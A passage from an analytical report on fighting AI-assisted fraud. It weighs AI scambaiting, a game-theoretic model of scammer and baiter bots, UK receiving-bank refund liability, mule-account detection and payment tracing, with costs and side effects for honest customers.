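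A rough calculation suggests that few baiters would be needed to wipe out a gang's profit. In the earlier example of a gang selling goods that don't exist, 1,000 AI conversations earned the gang £3,345 in the better case, and an unused mule account was worth about £1,680 in future income. Losing two unused accounts would therefore wipe out the profit. At a disclosure rate of 32%, that would take about six or seven baiters per thousand conversations. This assumes that every disclosure names a different unused account and that the bank closes it immediately, so the real number would be higher, perhaps much higher.

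Scammers will try to identify the baiters. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between AI scammers and AI baiters. After each message, the scammer re-estimates the chance that it is talking to a baiter, then decides whether to continue, probe or leave. It risks exposing an account if it trusts a baiter, and dropping a real victim if it is too suspicious. In the simulations, scamming became unprofitable once baiters exceeded a certain share of the people the scammer talked to. When both sides improved at the same rate, the baiters came out ahead.

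The model shares three authors with the email study, one of whom works for a company in this business, and its conclusion depends on assumptions about how well each side can detect the other. But the logic is sound, and it connects with Herley's analysis of why scammers filter their targets. AI makes a wasted conversation almost free, but if the target is a baiter, the gang loses an account. If gangs respond by screening people more strictly, they will lose some real victims too.

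Scammers can most easily get around baiting by taking cryptocurrency, because they can create a new wallet address for free. They could also demand a live video call or a small card payment before naming an account. Baiting could hurt honest people if a scammer who suspects a trap names a stranger's account, or if the bank freezes the account of a mule who thought the job was real. Banks should therefore treat a disclosed account as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

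### Pressure on the accounts that receive the money

The defences that do best on both tests target the receiving account, so they don't depend on what the victim believes. Britain made receiving banks pay half of each refund, a rule that doesn't require anyone to spot a lie. Afterwards, the firms with the worst inbound fraud rates improved most. The cost of handling claims grows with the number of successful scams, not attempted ones, and banks can reduce it by keeping mules out.

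Gangs respond by looking for weaker firms. The Payments Association, a trade body, describes in *A year of liability* how scammers move their receiving accounts to smaller institutions, which find it harder to pay half of a refund. This is compatible with the large improvements at the worst firms, since last year's weakest firm may be average this year. One small firm complained to Frontier that when it blocks a fraudster, the same person opens an account elsewhere. Better data sharing between firms would help, but some small firms doubt that it is worth the cost. Gangs can also ask for payments the refund rule doesn't cover, such as transfers abroad.

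Stricter account opening and more freezes burden honest customers. Frontier heard about an immobile victim who relied on online banking and suffered when a bank froze her account, but it concluded that the risk of firms shutting out legitimate customers was limited. Refunds also attract false claims. Suspected false claims at 18 firms rose from about 1,500 a quarter before the rule to 2,600 after it. Their value rose much less, from £2.4 million to £2.8 million, and the whole increase came from one group of medium-sized and large firms.

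Mule detection lets banks act before anyone complains. Its cost depends on how many accounts a bank has to watch, so it doesn't rise when gangs make more calls. In Project Hertha, models that flagged 1% of accounts found about half of the illicit ones. Gangs can replace accounts faster or keep each one's activity small, but both cost them money. Honest users risk having their accounts frozen, so banks need a quick way to correct mistakes.

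Tracing money through several accounts, as Brazil now does, is weaker on both tests. Software finds the later accounts easily, but every bank in the chain still has to decide whether its customer took part. The search also starts only when the victim complains, which in a romance scam may be months after the money has gone. In Britain, large banks that had signed the old refund code got back 19% of the value of their customers' claims from receiving firms, compared with 5% to 6% for small firms, probably because large banks notice fraud sooner and have staff who know whom to call. Gangs can beat tracing by cashing out faster, and honest shops that sold something to a mule may have their funds frozen.

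Cheap AI should make these defences more valuable, at least against scams limited by a shortage of accounts. A gang that can talk to ten times as many people still loses as many payments as before each time a bank closes one of its accounts. It can avoid this by sending a courier to collect cash, as Taiwan's gangs did, or by having the victim buy cryptocurrency and send it on. Then there is no receiving bank to act, and the victim's own bank, or someone else who can reach the victim in time, has to stop the payment.
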